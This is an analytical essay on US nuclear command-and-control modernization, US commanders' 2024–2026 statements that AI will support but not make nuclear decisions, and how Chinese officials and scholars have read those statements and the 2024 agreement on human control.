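# How China reads US nuclear command modernization and US statements on AI in nuclear decisions

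## Nuclear command systems, AI decision support and the Chinese sources

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the system of sensors, networks, facilities, procedures and people that warns a country's leaders of a nuclear attack and carries their orders to its nuclear forces. The United States is rebuilding its NC3 system. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) dates the last major upgrade to the 1980s and describes the current system as a patchwork of more than 250 components that accumulated over decades. New satellites will take over missile warning and protected communications, and new aircraft will replace the flying command posts. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that running and modernizing the system will cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034, according to the Congressional Research Service's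 *Defense Primer* (2026).

In 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for US nuclear forces, said that AI would help people decide faster within the nuclear command system, but that humans would still make the decision. Chinese officials, researchers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA, China's armed forces) and civilian scholars follow such statements closely. Some conclude that the United States is the main source of nuclear risk from AI. Whether their readings support that conclusion depends first on what AI would do in the system. The easiest way to see this is to follow a warning through it.

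### From warning to launch order

American planners follow what they call the "always/never" rule. The forces must always be able to carry out a president's launch order, and no weapon may ever go off without one. Speed helps meet the first requirement but leaves less time for the checks needed to meet the second.

Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket within minutes of liftoff, and ground radars then track the missile. Automation has long been part of this process. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes rule-based programs that identify a launch and its trajectory and pass the result to human operators for validation. Pathfinder, a newer tool at the US-Canadian air defence command NORAD, combines data from more than 300 sensors that used to be in separate systems. Machine learning could also distinguish signs of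 a launch from routine activity faster than analysts can.

The next step is to assess whether an attack is under way. The American system requires two independent sources that rely on different physical principles, such as radar and infrared, before it treats a warning as real. Software already calculates trajectories, likely impact points and time to target. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) explain in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* that AI could also help to tell warheads from decoys and check radar tracks against intelligence databases. Fewer false alarms would be a real gain. In 1979 a training tape at NORAD produced a false warning that led to a formal threat conference before officers stopped it. But Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, points out the difficulty that software that merges sensor data has to discard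 false signals and still preserve the separate confirmations required by the two-source rule.

If the warning holds up, a series of emergency conferences connects the president with the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, STRATCOM and others, who describe the attack and explain the options. According to the Congressional Research Service, missiles from Russia would take around 30 minutes to arrive and missiles from submarines near the coast perhaps half that, so by some estimates the president would have under 10 minutes to take in the briefing and choose. The options come from a library of prepared plans, which STRATCOM can adapt if time allows. AI could continuously generate and re-rank such options as the situation changes, and display their likely consequences.

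"Faster" can mean two things at this stage. If software sorts the data sooner, the president may gain minutes for deliberation, and Hays thinks well-designed AI could allow longer conferences among more people. If commanders instead use the saved minutes to act sooner, the whole process shortens and nobody gains time to think. "Accelerate" in an American statement could mean either, and much of the Chinese reaction depends on which is meant.

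Only the president can decide to use US nuclear weapons. An aide carries the war plans in a briefcase, the president proves his identity with codes on a card, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule a lawful order. Declared policy gives AI no part in this decision. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop", meaning that a person must take part, for every action critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use. The rule does not address how far software has already shaped what that person sees. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too much under stress, and adds that leaders may not know AI contributed to the intelligence they receive.

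Transmission is the last step. The Pentagon and STRATCOM turn the decision into short encrypted codes and send them over several channels at once, including very-low-frequency radio that reaches submerged submarines. Software can already compose the authenticated message once a human has decided. AI could find routes for it through a jammed or damaged network.

Analysts disagree about whether AI is being integrated into NC3. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal decision procedures. Two months earlier, Saltini and colleagues had judged that integration of cutting-edge AI was very probably under way. Because much of the system is secret, they inferred this from STRATCOM's stated priorities, other official documents and AI companies' work with the US nuclear weapons laboratories. The assessments differ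 partly because analysts define AI differently. Mishra and Reiner, for example, count Pathfinder and decades-old rule-based programs as AI. On the public evidence, an analyst in Beijing has good grounds to expect AI decision support in American NC3, meaning software that sorts data, assesses a situation or suggests options to a human who decides. That evidence does not give good grounds for saying that AI has authority over launch.

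### Stability and the smaller arsenal

Chinese writers discuss these issues in terms of strategic stability, a phrase they use in two ways. In Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*, a Chinese technical expert distinguishes a broad school, which uses the phrase to mean the overall steadiness of relations between states, from a narrow one, which uses it to mean low incentives to launch a nuclear attack or enter an arms race. The narrow sense is relevant here. It covers crisis stability, in which states have little incentive to strike first in a crisis, and arms race stability, in which they have little incentive to answer a rival's weapons with more of their own.

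Both rest on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. Leaders who doubt they have this ability have a reason to fire early in a crisis instead of waiting, and to build up their nuclear forces in peacetime.

A state whose nuclear force might not survive a first strike can protect it by adopting launch on warning, which means retaliating when sensors detect incoming missiles, before they land. The alternative is to ride out the attack and retaliate with whatever survives. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War*, the United States keeps both options open and deliberately does not say which it would choose, though its readiness to launch promptly has not changed since the Cold War. Critics of prompt launch point to the false warnings of the Cold War. Defenders reply that a president can always wait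 and that having both options strengthens deterrence.

China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 never to be the first to use nuclear weapons, a policy known as no first use. The United States has never made that promise. Launch on warning is hard to reconcile with no first use, because launching in response to a false warning would make China the first to use nuclear weapons. Fiona Cunningham, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told the podcast ChinaTalk that between 2014 and 2016 some of the Chinese experts she interviewed began to question whether the two were compatible.

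For decades China had a very small arsenal and protected it partly by hiding its size, since an attacker who does not know how many missiles exist cannot be sure of destroying them all. According to the Brookings essay, this secrecy stopped being enough as American detection improved, and China turned to mobile launchers and submarines. In the essay's account, the United States is in turn trying to counter these with anti-submarine operations, space-based tracking of mobile missiles and missile defence, an approach American strategists call damage limitation.

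Better target-finding that poses little threat to a large nuclear power could in principle leave a small one unable to retaliate. In a hypothetical case, a state has 300 warheads, a first strike destroys 90 per cent of them, and the attacker's interceptors can stop 20. Thirty warheads survive and ten get through. If better tracking raises the destroyed share to 97 per cent, nine survive and none get through. A state with 3,000 warheads would still land 70 against the same improved attack and interceptors.

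Faster decisions add to the worry because a mobile launcher is in danger only while the other side knows where it is. If the launcher moves every hour, a target list that takes three hours to update is useless against it, but one that updates in minutes may still be useful. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to update target lists in roughly this way as new intelligence arrives. So a tool that American officials present as help for a president under pressure can look to Beijing like a way to strike sooner after a launcher is sighted. Many of the networks involved also serve conventional forces, which makes it harder for an outsider to tell what an upgrade is for.

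Chinese experts disagree about how seriously AI threatens nuclear deterrence. Su and Yuan (2023), two researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, survey the Chinese-language literature in *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*. They quote some experts who think AI-assisted surveillance could allow a disarming strike. Others answer that data for finding hidden weapons remain scarce and that enough warheads would survive and penetrate defences, so no major power has a motive to strike first. A third view is that AI could do harm by weakening confidence in retaliation, even if it did not make a disarming strike possible. This last argument is hard to dismiss because leaders act on what they believe about their forces. Shanahan, writing from the American side, likewise thinks the mere perception of AI in a rival's nuclear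 command could be destabilizing.

### What a Chinese text can prove

Outsiders can learn a good deal from Chinese publications. The PLA has to teach its officers, and Cunningham told ChinaTalk that some Chinese bookshops sold its textbooks until about ten years ago. But open sources do not contain China's war plans or show what its leaders would do in a crisis. Cunningham also stressed that top civilian leaders set nuclear policy. Military officers cannot change the no-first-use policy, though they debate it in print.

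It therefore makes sense to rank the sources by their authority over policy. The ranking below is a rough guide, and the lower rows overlap.

| Kind of text | What it can prove | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Statements by leaders and the Foreign Ministry, including position papers | What the government has promised or formally holds | Binds, politically |
| Government white papers | Declared policy and military priorities at the date of issue | Binds, politically |
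| Defence Ministry briefings | The official reaction to a particular event | Signals |
| Articles in *PLA Daily*, the military's newspaper | Which arguments the military wants its readers to hear | Signals |
| Studies from the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's senior research institute | What military researchers think and may be recommending | Authors' view, with some institutional weight |
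| University and think-tank papers | What one scholar argues | Author's view |
| State media commentary | Which message the authorities are content to spread | Signals a tone; weak evidence of policy or fact |

No court enforces these commitments, and Michael Horowitz, a former US defence official, objected in the same ChinaTalk conversation that leaders who feared for the regime's survival could abandon no first use. A public promise still makes that harder. The 1964 statement became the basis for the strategy that China's missile forces received almost a decade later, and Cunningham describes it as an orthodoxy that even civilian leaders would find hard to change.

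A binding text also commits the government only to its actual words. The Chinese government's 2021 position paper on military AI says that weapon systems must remain under human control. Su and Yuan observe that it does not explicitly mention nuclear weapons, so it does not prove that China promised to keep a human in the loop for nuclear command. Scholars and some PLA officers broadly agreed in their writing that AI should stay in a supporting role and humans should make the final decision. This is good evidence of expert opinion at the time, but it committed nobody. Translation can also mislead. The official English version of the 2015 defence white paper uses "smart" for the Chinese term that specialists translate as "intelligentized", the PLA's word for warfare built around AI.

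Chinese studies of American plans, such as Ding and Jiang's 2025 article on AI in US nuclear forces, also have to be read with their footnotes, because their arguments may come from Western scholars. Cunningham found PLA journal articles on military AI whose footnotes cited Horowitz's work in English, and Su and Yuan quote two PLA analysts who follow a 2019 article by the Western scholar James Johnson. If a Chinese author's warning that American AI threatens stability started in an American or British journal, it can still be right, but it repeats the earlier argument and adds no new evidence.

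Chinese writers may conclude from US plans that the United States is the main AI-related nuclear risk, or they may start with that claim and interpret the plans to fit it. Signs that a writer is reasoning from the evidence include naming specific American programmes or statements, reporting the US promise to keep a human in the loop even while doubting it, and explaining how the danger arises. If the claim came first, the American details will be vague or interchangeable, and changing them will not change the conclusion.

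The claim that the United States is the "main source" is also comparative. China's arsenal is small, so its leaders have a sound reason to worry about American target-finding and speed, whatever their propagandists write. But supporting the claim would require judging Russia's systems, and China's own, by the same standard.

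## What US Strategic Command said in 2024 about AI

The American statements that Chinese writers respond to come mainly from three public appearances by General Cotton in the second half of 2024. Transcripts exist for the last two and are worth consulting because press reports changed the meaning of one important sentence.

### The August briefing

On 13 August Cotton took questions from reporters on the sidelines of STRATCOM's annual deterrence conference. According to The Washington Times (2024), he said that the command receives so much intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance data that AI could help people analyse it, but that AI would not authorize nuclear operations. He referred to *WarGames*, a 1983 film in which a computer called WOPR controls the US missile force, and told the reporters that visitors to STRATCOM "will not see a WOPR there". He hoped that China and Russia took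 the same view. He also doubted that anyone would want a machine to decide whether to use even conventional weapons with no human in the loop.

That day, Cotton also suggested that the United States might need a larger nuclear force to "hold adversaries at risk", and said STRATCOM was studying whether to put more warheads on its land-based missiles. A Chinese planner may have noticed this at least as much as his remarks on AI. He did not connect the two subjects, but anyone who read about the briefing saw the reassurance alongside the possible build-up.

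### The Omaha speech

The speech that drew most of the attention was Cotton's keynote on 28 October 2024 at the Defense Department's intelligence information systems conference in Omaha. 404 Media's *Why the US General In Charge of Nuclear Weapons Said He Needs AI* dates it to the 27th, but the official transcript (Cotton's *2024 Department of Defense Intelligence Information System worldwide conference keynote address*, 2024) and the Defense Intelligence Agency's video (*DoDIIS Worldwide Conference 2024 Day One, Part 3*, 2024) both give the 28th.

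His audience built and ran military networks, and most of the speech was about networks, data and recruitment. On AI, he said STRATCOM was developing "human-led decision support tools" to help leaders respond to complex situations when time is short. To get "faster and better decisions", he wanted machines to take over as much manual data entry as possible, and to analyse and display information when decisions were urgent.

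Cotton gave several reasons. He said that the existing NC3 systems were old and that adversaries might attack or manipulate the networks. STRATCOM held more data than its staff could use, in incompatible formats, and new software took a long time to get permission to operate. He also said that the United States faced two nuclear near-peers for the first time, that China would probably have 1,000 warheads by 2030, and that the country "simply must maintain and expand" its lead in AI.

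He said that "we must never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us." He also called for research into unexpected behaviour by AI models, effects that cascade from them, and the "indirect integration of AI into nuclear decision-making processes". The last item is important because AI can influence a nuclear decision without being installed in the nuclear system, for instance through an intelligence assessment that a model helped to write.

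Two trade reports punctuated Cotton's remark about human control differently from the official transcript, and this changed its meaning. In the transcript, Cotton says that advanced systems can inform people faster but "we must always maintain a human decision in the loop". In the next sentence, he says the organization must become "data-centric" to maximize the adoption of these capabilities and keep its edge over adversaries. Breaking Defense's *AI has role to play in protecting American nuclear C2 systems* (2024) and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss* (2024) ran the two sentences together, so that Cotton seems to want a human in the loop in order to speed up the adoption of AI. The official punctuation makes better sense because the lines that follow are all about data management, although punctuation can't be heard in speech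 and the transcript is rough in places (it has "unattended consequences" where he must have meant unintended ones). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World* still used the other version in December 2025.

Some passages would worry a Chinese reader even in the correct version. Cotton said that superiority in AI and information technology "allows for a more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities". He also said that technological superiority helps deterrence by creating uncertainty in adversaries' calculations. He did not address how the same uncertainty might destabilize a country with a small arsenal. But these were general remarks to a technical audience, and he described no tool for finding Chinese launchers or striking them sooner.

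### The interview at CSIS

Cotton returned to the subject on 19 November at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, a few days after Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed in Lima on human control of nuclear use. According to the transcript, CSIS's *Sea, Land, Air, and NC3* (2024), he complained that people had taken his October speech to mean he wanted AI to make the nuclear decision, which was "absolutely not what I said".

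This time he described what AI would do. It would save "terabytes of data that would otherwise hit the floor" because his staff could not get through it all. It would also process reconnaissance products, track the condition of US forces and help the planning staff. He said that STRATCOM would never have a WOPR, the computer in the film WarGames, and that no machine would present forces to the president. He also said he had been one of the first senior commanders to issue a formal document on what his command may and may not do with AI.

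Cotton's main example was the time he needs to give the president options. If the president told him, "here's what I want you to do," Cotton would like to promise options in a couple of minutes, whereas today he might have to ask for a couple of hours. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *STRATCOM Boss* (2024) summarized the interview in much the same way.

This example clarifies the meaning of "faster" more than anything in the Omaha speech. A president with less than ten minutes before missiles land could not wait hours for a plan, so Cotton must have had a slower crisis in mind. In his example, the staff's work takes less time, but the president could still take as long as the situation allows. The example does not mention an enemy attack, and the United States has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first, so a Chinese reader could reasonably take the example to cover a first strike as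 well as retaliation.

### What the money is buying

Cotton admitted at CSIS that he had found it hard to persuade people to replace a system that still works. He compared the system to a 1960s car that runs but needs constant attention from mechanics. Robert Kehler, a former STRATCOM commander who spoke after him, said that some spare parts come from museums. He called it both good and bad news that much of the equipment is too old to hack.

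Cotton said there were 205 NC3 systems, about 68 per cent of them in the Air Force, and that some 110 people across the government thought they had a vote on the programme. His answer was a staged roadmap that covers what the forces need to fight tonight, then what they need within five years, and then everything later. The table shows the main parts of the work, as Hays describes them.

| Task | In service now | Replacement or upgrade | Money and timing |
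|---|---|---|---|
| Missile warning from space | A few large infrared satellites in high orbit | New infrared satellites, plus tracking satellites in several orbits | Under way |
| Processing of warning data on the ground | Older ground stations | FORGE, a new ground system | Award announced in May 2025 |
| Early-warning radar | Cold War radars | Better sensitivity, data fusion and protection against hacking | In phases |
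| Protected communications | AEHF satellites | Evolved Strategic Satcom | $2.8 billion for the first two satellites, July 2025; to take over by the 2030s |
| Flying command post for national leaders | E-4B aircraft | Survivable Airborne Operations Center | $13 billion contract, April 2024 |
| Airborne link to submarines and missile fields | E-6B aircraft | Longer service life, better satellite links | Navy accepted an upgraded aircraft in June 2023 |
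| Detection of nuclear explosions | Sensors carried mainly on GPS satellites | Modernization planned | Behind the rest |

Most of this has reasons that do not depend on AI. For example, the Pentagon is spreading the work of its warning satellites across many more satellites because China and Russia have been testing weapons against spacecraft. John Hyten, who led STRATCOM before Cotton, called the warning satellites "big, fat, juicy targets" in 2017.

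The documented uses of AI in these programmes are mostly still planned. According to Hays, the new communications satellites will have an open design so that AI can be added later to manage traffic and spot faults. Future networks are supposed to use AI to combine data from American and allied radars and satellites, and to divide missile tracking among them. As for current use, Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, mention cybersecurity for NC3. They judge that AI in nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and has used AI for intelligence and planning in its operations in Iran. This is good evidence against a rush to automate nuclear command. It is weaker evidence on indirect integration, because AI output from intelligence analysis and planning could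 influence a nuclear decision.

The new satellites make that more likely. Today's main warning and communications satellites have passed a formal certification, which tests whether a system will do exactly what it should, even under attack. Hays warns that the large new constellations are going up faster than anyone can work out how to certify them. A signal from one of the existing satellites might be enough to wake the president. Hays leaves open how much weight officers should give to data from many cheaper sensors of uneven quality, and what happens to certification if AI combines that data.

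AEHF satellites are certified for nuclear orders but mostly carry conventional traffic, which further complicates matters for outside observers. Kehler asked whether the United States could realistically tell an opponent to leave such satellites alone while using them to fight a conventional war. When asked whether China would respect the Cold War custom of leaving warning and communications satellites alone, Cotton said he hoped so and would love to discuss it with his Chinese counterparts.

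### What "in the loop" covers

Cotton repeatedly made a promise that comes from the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. It covers both informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons, so it is broader than a promise that a human will give the launch order. Cotton used the same wording in a written statement to the Senate in March 2025, which Hays quotes. Donald Trump was president by then, so STRATCOM was still describing the commitment as its policy after the administration that made it had left office.

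Congress put a related principle into law in section 1638 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025, which makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". The passage Hays quotes lists the functioning of the weapons, the validation of messages from commanders, and the principle that humans must act to carry out a president's decision. The provision is narrower than the 2022 promise in one respect, because it requires human action in carrying out the decision but not in informing it. It is also weaker than a ban, because it is a statement of policy and uses the word "should".

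Both leave open how much software can shape the decision. Suppose software receives 10,000 sensor readings in an hour, discards 9,990 as noise and shows an officer the other ten, with one marked as a probable launch. The officer reviews the ten and confirms the launch. A planning tool then ranks forty possible responses and displays the top three, and the president picks one. The promise holds, because a person took part at every stage and the president decided. But nobody looked at the discarded readings or the other thirty-seven plans. Whether that matters depends on how good the software is and whether the people using it have the time and means to check it.

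TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) quotes Major General Ty Neuman, then in charge of plans at Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the bombers and land-based missiles. He told a 2025 conference that humans must stay in the loop because, if someone has corrupted the data, there is no way to tell whether the AI's output is sound. The human would make sure that the data was "exactly right". But an officer can do that only by comparing the output with another source, so the requirement for two independent sensors matters at least as much as the presence of a human.

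### From Cotton to Correll

American officers have become more openly enthusiastic about AI since 2024, but they still say that humans will keep authority over it. In his March 2025 statement, Cotton wrote that STRATCOM would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making" and spoke of moving towards AI in the "nuclear systems architecture". He said AI would remain subordinate to human authority. Neuman went further at the 2025 conference, saying that AI "has to be part of" the next NC3 system and that "if we don't consider AI, then we're going to lose". He wanted AI to choose the fastest and safest path for a message from the president to the forces, which he thought no human operator could do among so many signals. Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force suggested using AI to predict when equipment will need maintenance. Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara told the audience that the president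 will always make the decision.

Admiral Richard Correll, who had been Cotton's deputy, took over STRATCOM on 5 December 2025. He has treated AI as part of the general modernization. Salem's *STRATCOM* reports that at the command's 2026 deterrence symposium he listed the integration of AI and autonomous systems alongside new missiles, bombers, submarines and NC3. The same month, he spoke in Tampa at the intelligence conference that Cotton had addressed when it was held in Omaha. Breaking Defense's *No such thing as a regional conflict anymore, STRATCOM chief says* (2026) opened with his warning that controlling information may come to matter as much as controlling territory.

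In GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*, Correll said that the first nation to harness AI fully and responsibly, in command and control among other fields, "will have a profound, possibly existential advantage". He said AI would not replace humans for key decisions. It would give leaders more warning by flagging signs of change before an analyst could see them, and it would model missions quickly. He wanted AI to strengthen deterrence, preserve human judgment and reduce the risk of miscalculation, but he conceded that the United States was "not where we need to be yet".

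Correll's claim that whoever comes first gains an existential advantage is a stronger argument for speed than anything Cotton said in 2024. It gives any country that believes it a reason to hurry, China as much as the United States. A Chinese writer who wants evidence that American statements encourage an arms race would do better to quote Correll than the Omaha speech.

### The argument inside the United States

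None of these American officers or analysts proposes letting AI order a launch. They disagree about how AI would affect the minutes before a human decides whether to launch.

Sarah Mineiro, a space policy specialist who spoke on the CSIS panel after Cotton, argued that computers should recognize patterns and search for anomalies in huge flows of data, which could give the president "a couple more minutes" for judgment. She also wanted people to specify what they mean by AI, since recognizing a missile's flight path is very different from automating the use of a weapon. She would accept almost no risk in nuclear command. The Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* also favours a restricted role for AI. It quotes Shanahan, who disagrees and thinks the dangers of much faster decisions, or of less human involvement in launch, probably outweigh the benefits.

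Mineiro and Shanahan disagree less than it seems. Mineiro assumes the president will get the saved minutes, while Shanahan fears that the whole process will speed up. Cotton's statements, particularly his example at CSIS, fit Mineiro's view better. But no American official has publicly explained what would stop commanders from using the time to act sooner, as they would be under pressure to do in a crisis.

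Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, had a different complaint. He told 404 Media that most of the Omaha speech becomes mundane if one replaces "AI" with "computer analysis." He was concerned about how people learn from errors. After past false alarms, investigators could usually find the cause, such as a broken chip or sunlight reflecting off clouds, and operators read the system differently from then on. In 1960, a radar mistook the moon rising over Norway for a Soviet missile attack, and engineers could trace and explain the error. When a machine-learning system makes an error, there may be no such explanation. Wellerstein did not think this ruled AI out, because testers can describe the kinds of mistakes a model makes without knowing why it makes them, but he thought both the operators and the people who decide would have to know those mistakes well. His objection seems stronger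 than the more common one about killer robots, since it applies even if every American promise about human control is sincere.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* argues that the government should assess the risks before it goes further. It predicts that AI will arrive first in early-warning sensors and decision support, and accepts that better detection could strengthen deterrence if the hazards are managed. Those hazards include automation bias, invented output, software vulnerabilities and the erosion of second-strike capability. The last is also the main Chinese worry, raised here by American analysts about their own country's programme.

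By November 2026, the debate had moved on to details. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) starts from the fact that early warning is already partly automated and asks how AI might change the way information is processed, verified and presented. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), human launch authority will mean little unless agreements between states turn the broad principle into working safeguards. That criticism applies equally to the promise in the 2022 review and to the Lima agreement, which Scharre and Depp welcome as a first step.

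## China's response in 2024 and the agreement on human control

The American promise to keep a human in the loop bound only the United States. During 2024, American diplomats tried to get China to make a similar promise, and in November President Xi Jinping agreed to part of it. Chinese officials said little in public about their reasons. Most of what outsiders know comes from press briefings, readouts (short summaries that governments issue after meetings) and remarks by American officials.

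### Dean's call in May

On 2 May 2024 Paul Dean, a senior arms control official at the State Department, told reporters that the United States had made a "clear and strong commitment" to total human control over nuclear weapons. According to Asia Financial, he said it "would welcome a similar statement by China and the Russian Federation". NDTV's *US Urges China, Russia To Declare Only Humans, Not AI, Control Nuclear* reported that Dean thought such a statement would be especially welcome from the P5, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council.

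The United States, Britain and France had already made the commitment that Dean was asking China to make. In a paper for the 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, they promised human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on the use of nuclear weapons. Bell (2024), in *Remarks at NPT PrepCom Side Event on Technological Complexity and Nuclear Reduction*, called this a "clear red line" and said that Washington had encouraged China and Russia to follow. She also said that the treaty's five nuclear-weapon states had not reached consensus on a set of American proposals from 2023, including one to keep a human in the loop for nuclear command.

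China's Defence Ministry did not immediately respond when Reuters asked for comment. The Foreign Ministry does not seem to have answered Dean in public either. No reporter asks about Dean's proposal, and neither spokesman raises it, in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on May 6, 2024* or in the ministry's transcripts of its regular briefings on 7, 8, 10, 13 and 14 May. The closest exchange came on 14 May, when a Japanese broadcaster asked about the AI talks that opened in Geneva that day, and Wang Wenbin answered without mentioning nuclear weapons. The ministry may have replied to Dean on another day or through another channel, but there is no known official statement of why it declined.

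China's general position suggests what those grounds would have been. In February, it had urged the largest nuclear powers to negotiate a treaty on no first use among themselves. An analyst quoted in GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot* expected Beijing to hold back from a statement on AI because the United States would neither adopt no first use nor reduce its stockpile. This position is reasonable for a country with a small arsenal. If Chinese leaders fear an American first strike, they gain little from a promise that a human would order it, whereas a no-first-use treaty would address that fear directly, as far as any promise can.

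Bonnie Jenkins, then the US under secretary of state for arms control, told senators on 15 May that she knew of a specific Chinese no-first-use proposal, but questioned how that policy fitted with China's nuclear build-up. Liang and Kuramitsu (2024), in *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals*, also report her testimony that China had given no substantive response to three other US proposals: notice of missile launches, a crisis hotline, and measures to avoid clashes in space. China had also declined a second meeting on arms control after the one in November 2023. Since China was turning down nearly everything on the nuclear agenda, its silence towards Dean is weak evidence of what it thought about AI.

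### The Geneva talks

Twelve days after Dean spoke, Chinese and American officials met in Geneva for their first government talks on AI. Biden and Xi had agreed to hold the talks when they met in San Francisco the previous November. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, chaired the meeting with Seth Center of the State Department and Tarun Chhabra of the White House National Security Council.

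Nuclear command had no clear place on the agenda. The day before the talks, a US spokesperson declined to confirm that it would be a priority. China's Foreign Ministry said the purpose was to exchange views on AI risks, global governance and "other issues of respective concern". Harjani (2024), a researcher at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, wrote that the two sides had not aimed for substantive outcomes, and suggested human control of nuclear weapons as a subject for later rounds.

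The two governments' accounts suggest that they came to talk about different things. The National Security Council said that the delegations had discussed their approaches to AI safety and that the Americans had raised China's "misuse" of AI. According to the Associated Press, the Chinese delegation criticized American limits on exporting hardware needed for AI research. Geopolitechs, a newsletter that translated the Chinese readout, found very limited consensus in it and no agreement. Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) carried the polite official description in its headline and, directly below it, experts' view that "US hegemony" undermined AI cooperation in general. Neither side's account, as reported at the time, mentions nuclear weapons.

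Chhabra gave a different account of China's response in June. He told a conference at the Council on Foreign Relations that the United States did not think autonomous systems "should be getting near any decision to launch a nuclear weapon", and that all countries should agree to that. The Washington Times (2024) reported him as saying that China did not agree, and that at Geneva it had rejected limits on AI in its nuclear forces.

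This is the strongest evidence that China opposed the principle itself, but it is not very strong. The newspaper quotes Chhabra on the American position but only paraphrases the Chinese rejection. The paraphrase could describe a delegation that argued against human control, or one that would not commit itself at a meeting where nobody expected commitments. The second seems more likely, because China's envoy to the UN had spoken in favor of human control of weapons in March, according to GZERO Media, and no Chinese official is known to have defended letting a machine launch nuclear weapons. At the same conference, Kurt Campbell, the deputy secretary of state, said that China was reluctant to discuss anything that might limit the growth of its arsenal but might be willing to talk about AI. He thought both countries understood "on some level" the problems AI posed for nuclear command.

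Chhabra also said that Geneva was not the place to negotiate American "technology protection measures", which ruled out the subject the Chinese delegation cared about most. The two governments took a long time to return to talks on AI. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (a Tsinghua University collection on AI in the two countries), write that the presidents agreed to resume them in May 2026.

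### The Seoul blueprint

In September 2024 South Korea hosted an international summit on military AI, which ended with a "blueprint for action". China was one of roughly 30 countries that sent government representatives but did not back the document. Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024), an AFP report, has a misleading headline, because the blueprint was non-binding and dealt with military AI in general. However, its passage on nuclear weapons repeated the 2022 paper's broad wording on human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing a decision on nuclear use.

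When reporters pressed her the next day, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning referred to Xi's Global Initiative for AI Governance, announced in October 2023, but did not explain why China had stayed out. Beijing had backed a similar call to action at the previous year's summit (Fox News, 2024).

The head of the Chinese delegation, Ma Shengkun, gave a little more detail. Global Times' *Chinese delegation elaborates on China’s principles of AI governance at summit* (2024) reports that he asked all countries, "especially the major powers", to be prudent and responsible with military AI, to respect the security concerns of others, and to avoid misperception and an arms race. His request obviously applies to the United States, but he did not name it. The newspaper also accused foreign media, including Reuters, of hyping China's absence from the list of supporters.

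### Cotton's remarks in China

There is no known official Chinese reaction to General Cotton's 2024 remarks on AI. Chinese officials commented on other aspects of US nuclear policy soon after each of his three appearances.

On 29 August, sixteen days after Cotton suggested in a briefing that the United States might need a larger nuclear force, Defence Ministry spokesperson Wu Qian objected to the expansion of the American arsenal. He said Washington was using a non-existent "China nuclear threat" as a pretext (China Daily, 2024). His remarks would answer that part of Cotton's briefing, although he may have had something else in mind.

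On 31 October, three days after the Omaha speech, a reporter asked the ministry about a US intelligence assessment of China's build-up. The ministry published the exchange under the headline *国防部:美国在核问题上拿着手电筒只照别人不照自己* ("Defence Ministry: On nuclear issues, the United States shines its flashlight only on others, not on itself"). Spokesperson Zhang Xiaogang said the United States had the world's largest nuclear arsenal (Russia's is larger by most independent counts), kept a policy of first use and threatened other countries with nuclear weapons. He said China kept its forces at the minimum it needed and would not join an arms race.

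The third case is the most telling because the Foreign Ministry was answering an officer from STRATCOM itself. Rear Admiral Thomas Buchanan had spoken at CSIS, the think tank where Cotton gave his November interview, about the conditions under which the United States might accept a nuclear exchange. Chinese media reported him as saying that the country would want to keep part of its arsenal afterwards to deter others. Global Times' *US should fulfill its special and priority responsibility for nuclear disarmament* (2024) reports spokesperson Lin Jian's reply of 21 November. Lin called Buchanan's remarks outdated thinking in pursuit of hegemony and "absolute strategic advantage". He said the United States had destabilized the strategic balance by upgrading its bombers, submarines and land-based missiles, giving nuclear weapons a larger role in its policy, strengthening nuclear arrangements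 with its allies, and moving medium-range missiles and missile defences forward.

Neither Zhang nor Lin mentioned AI. Reporters had not asked about it, so their silence does not prove that the government was unconcerned. But Lin was free to choose his examples, and he chose missiles, alliances and doctrine, even though Cotton had talked about AI at the same think tank two days earlier. If Beijing already saw American AI as a leading source of nuclear risk, it did not use this opportunity to emphasize that risk.

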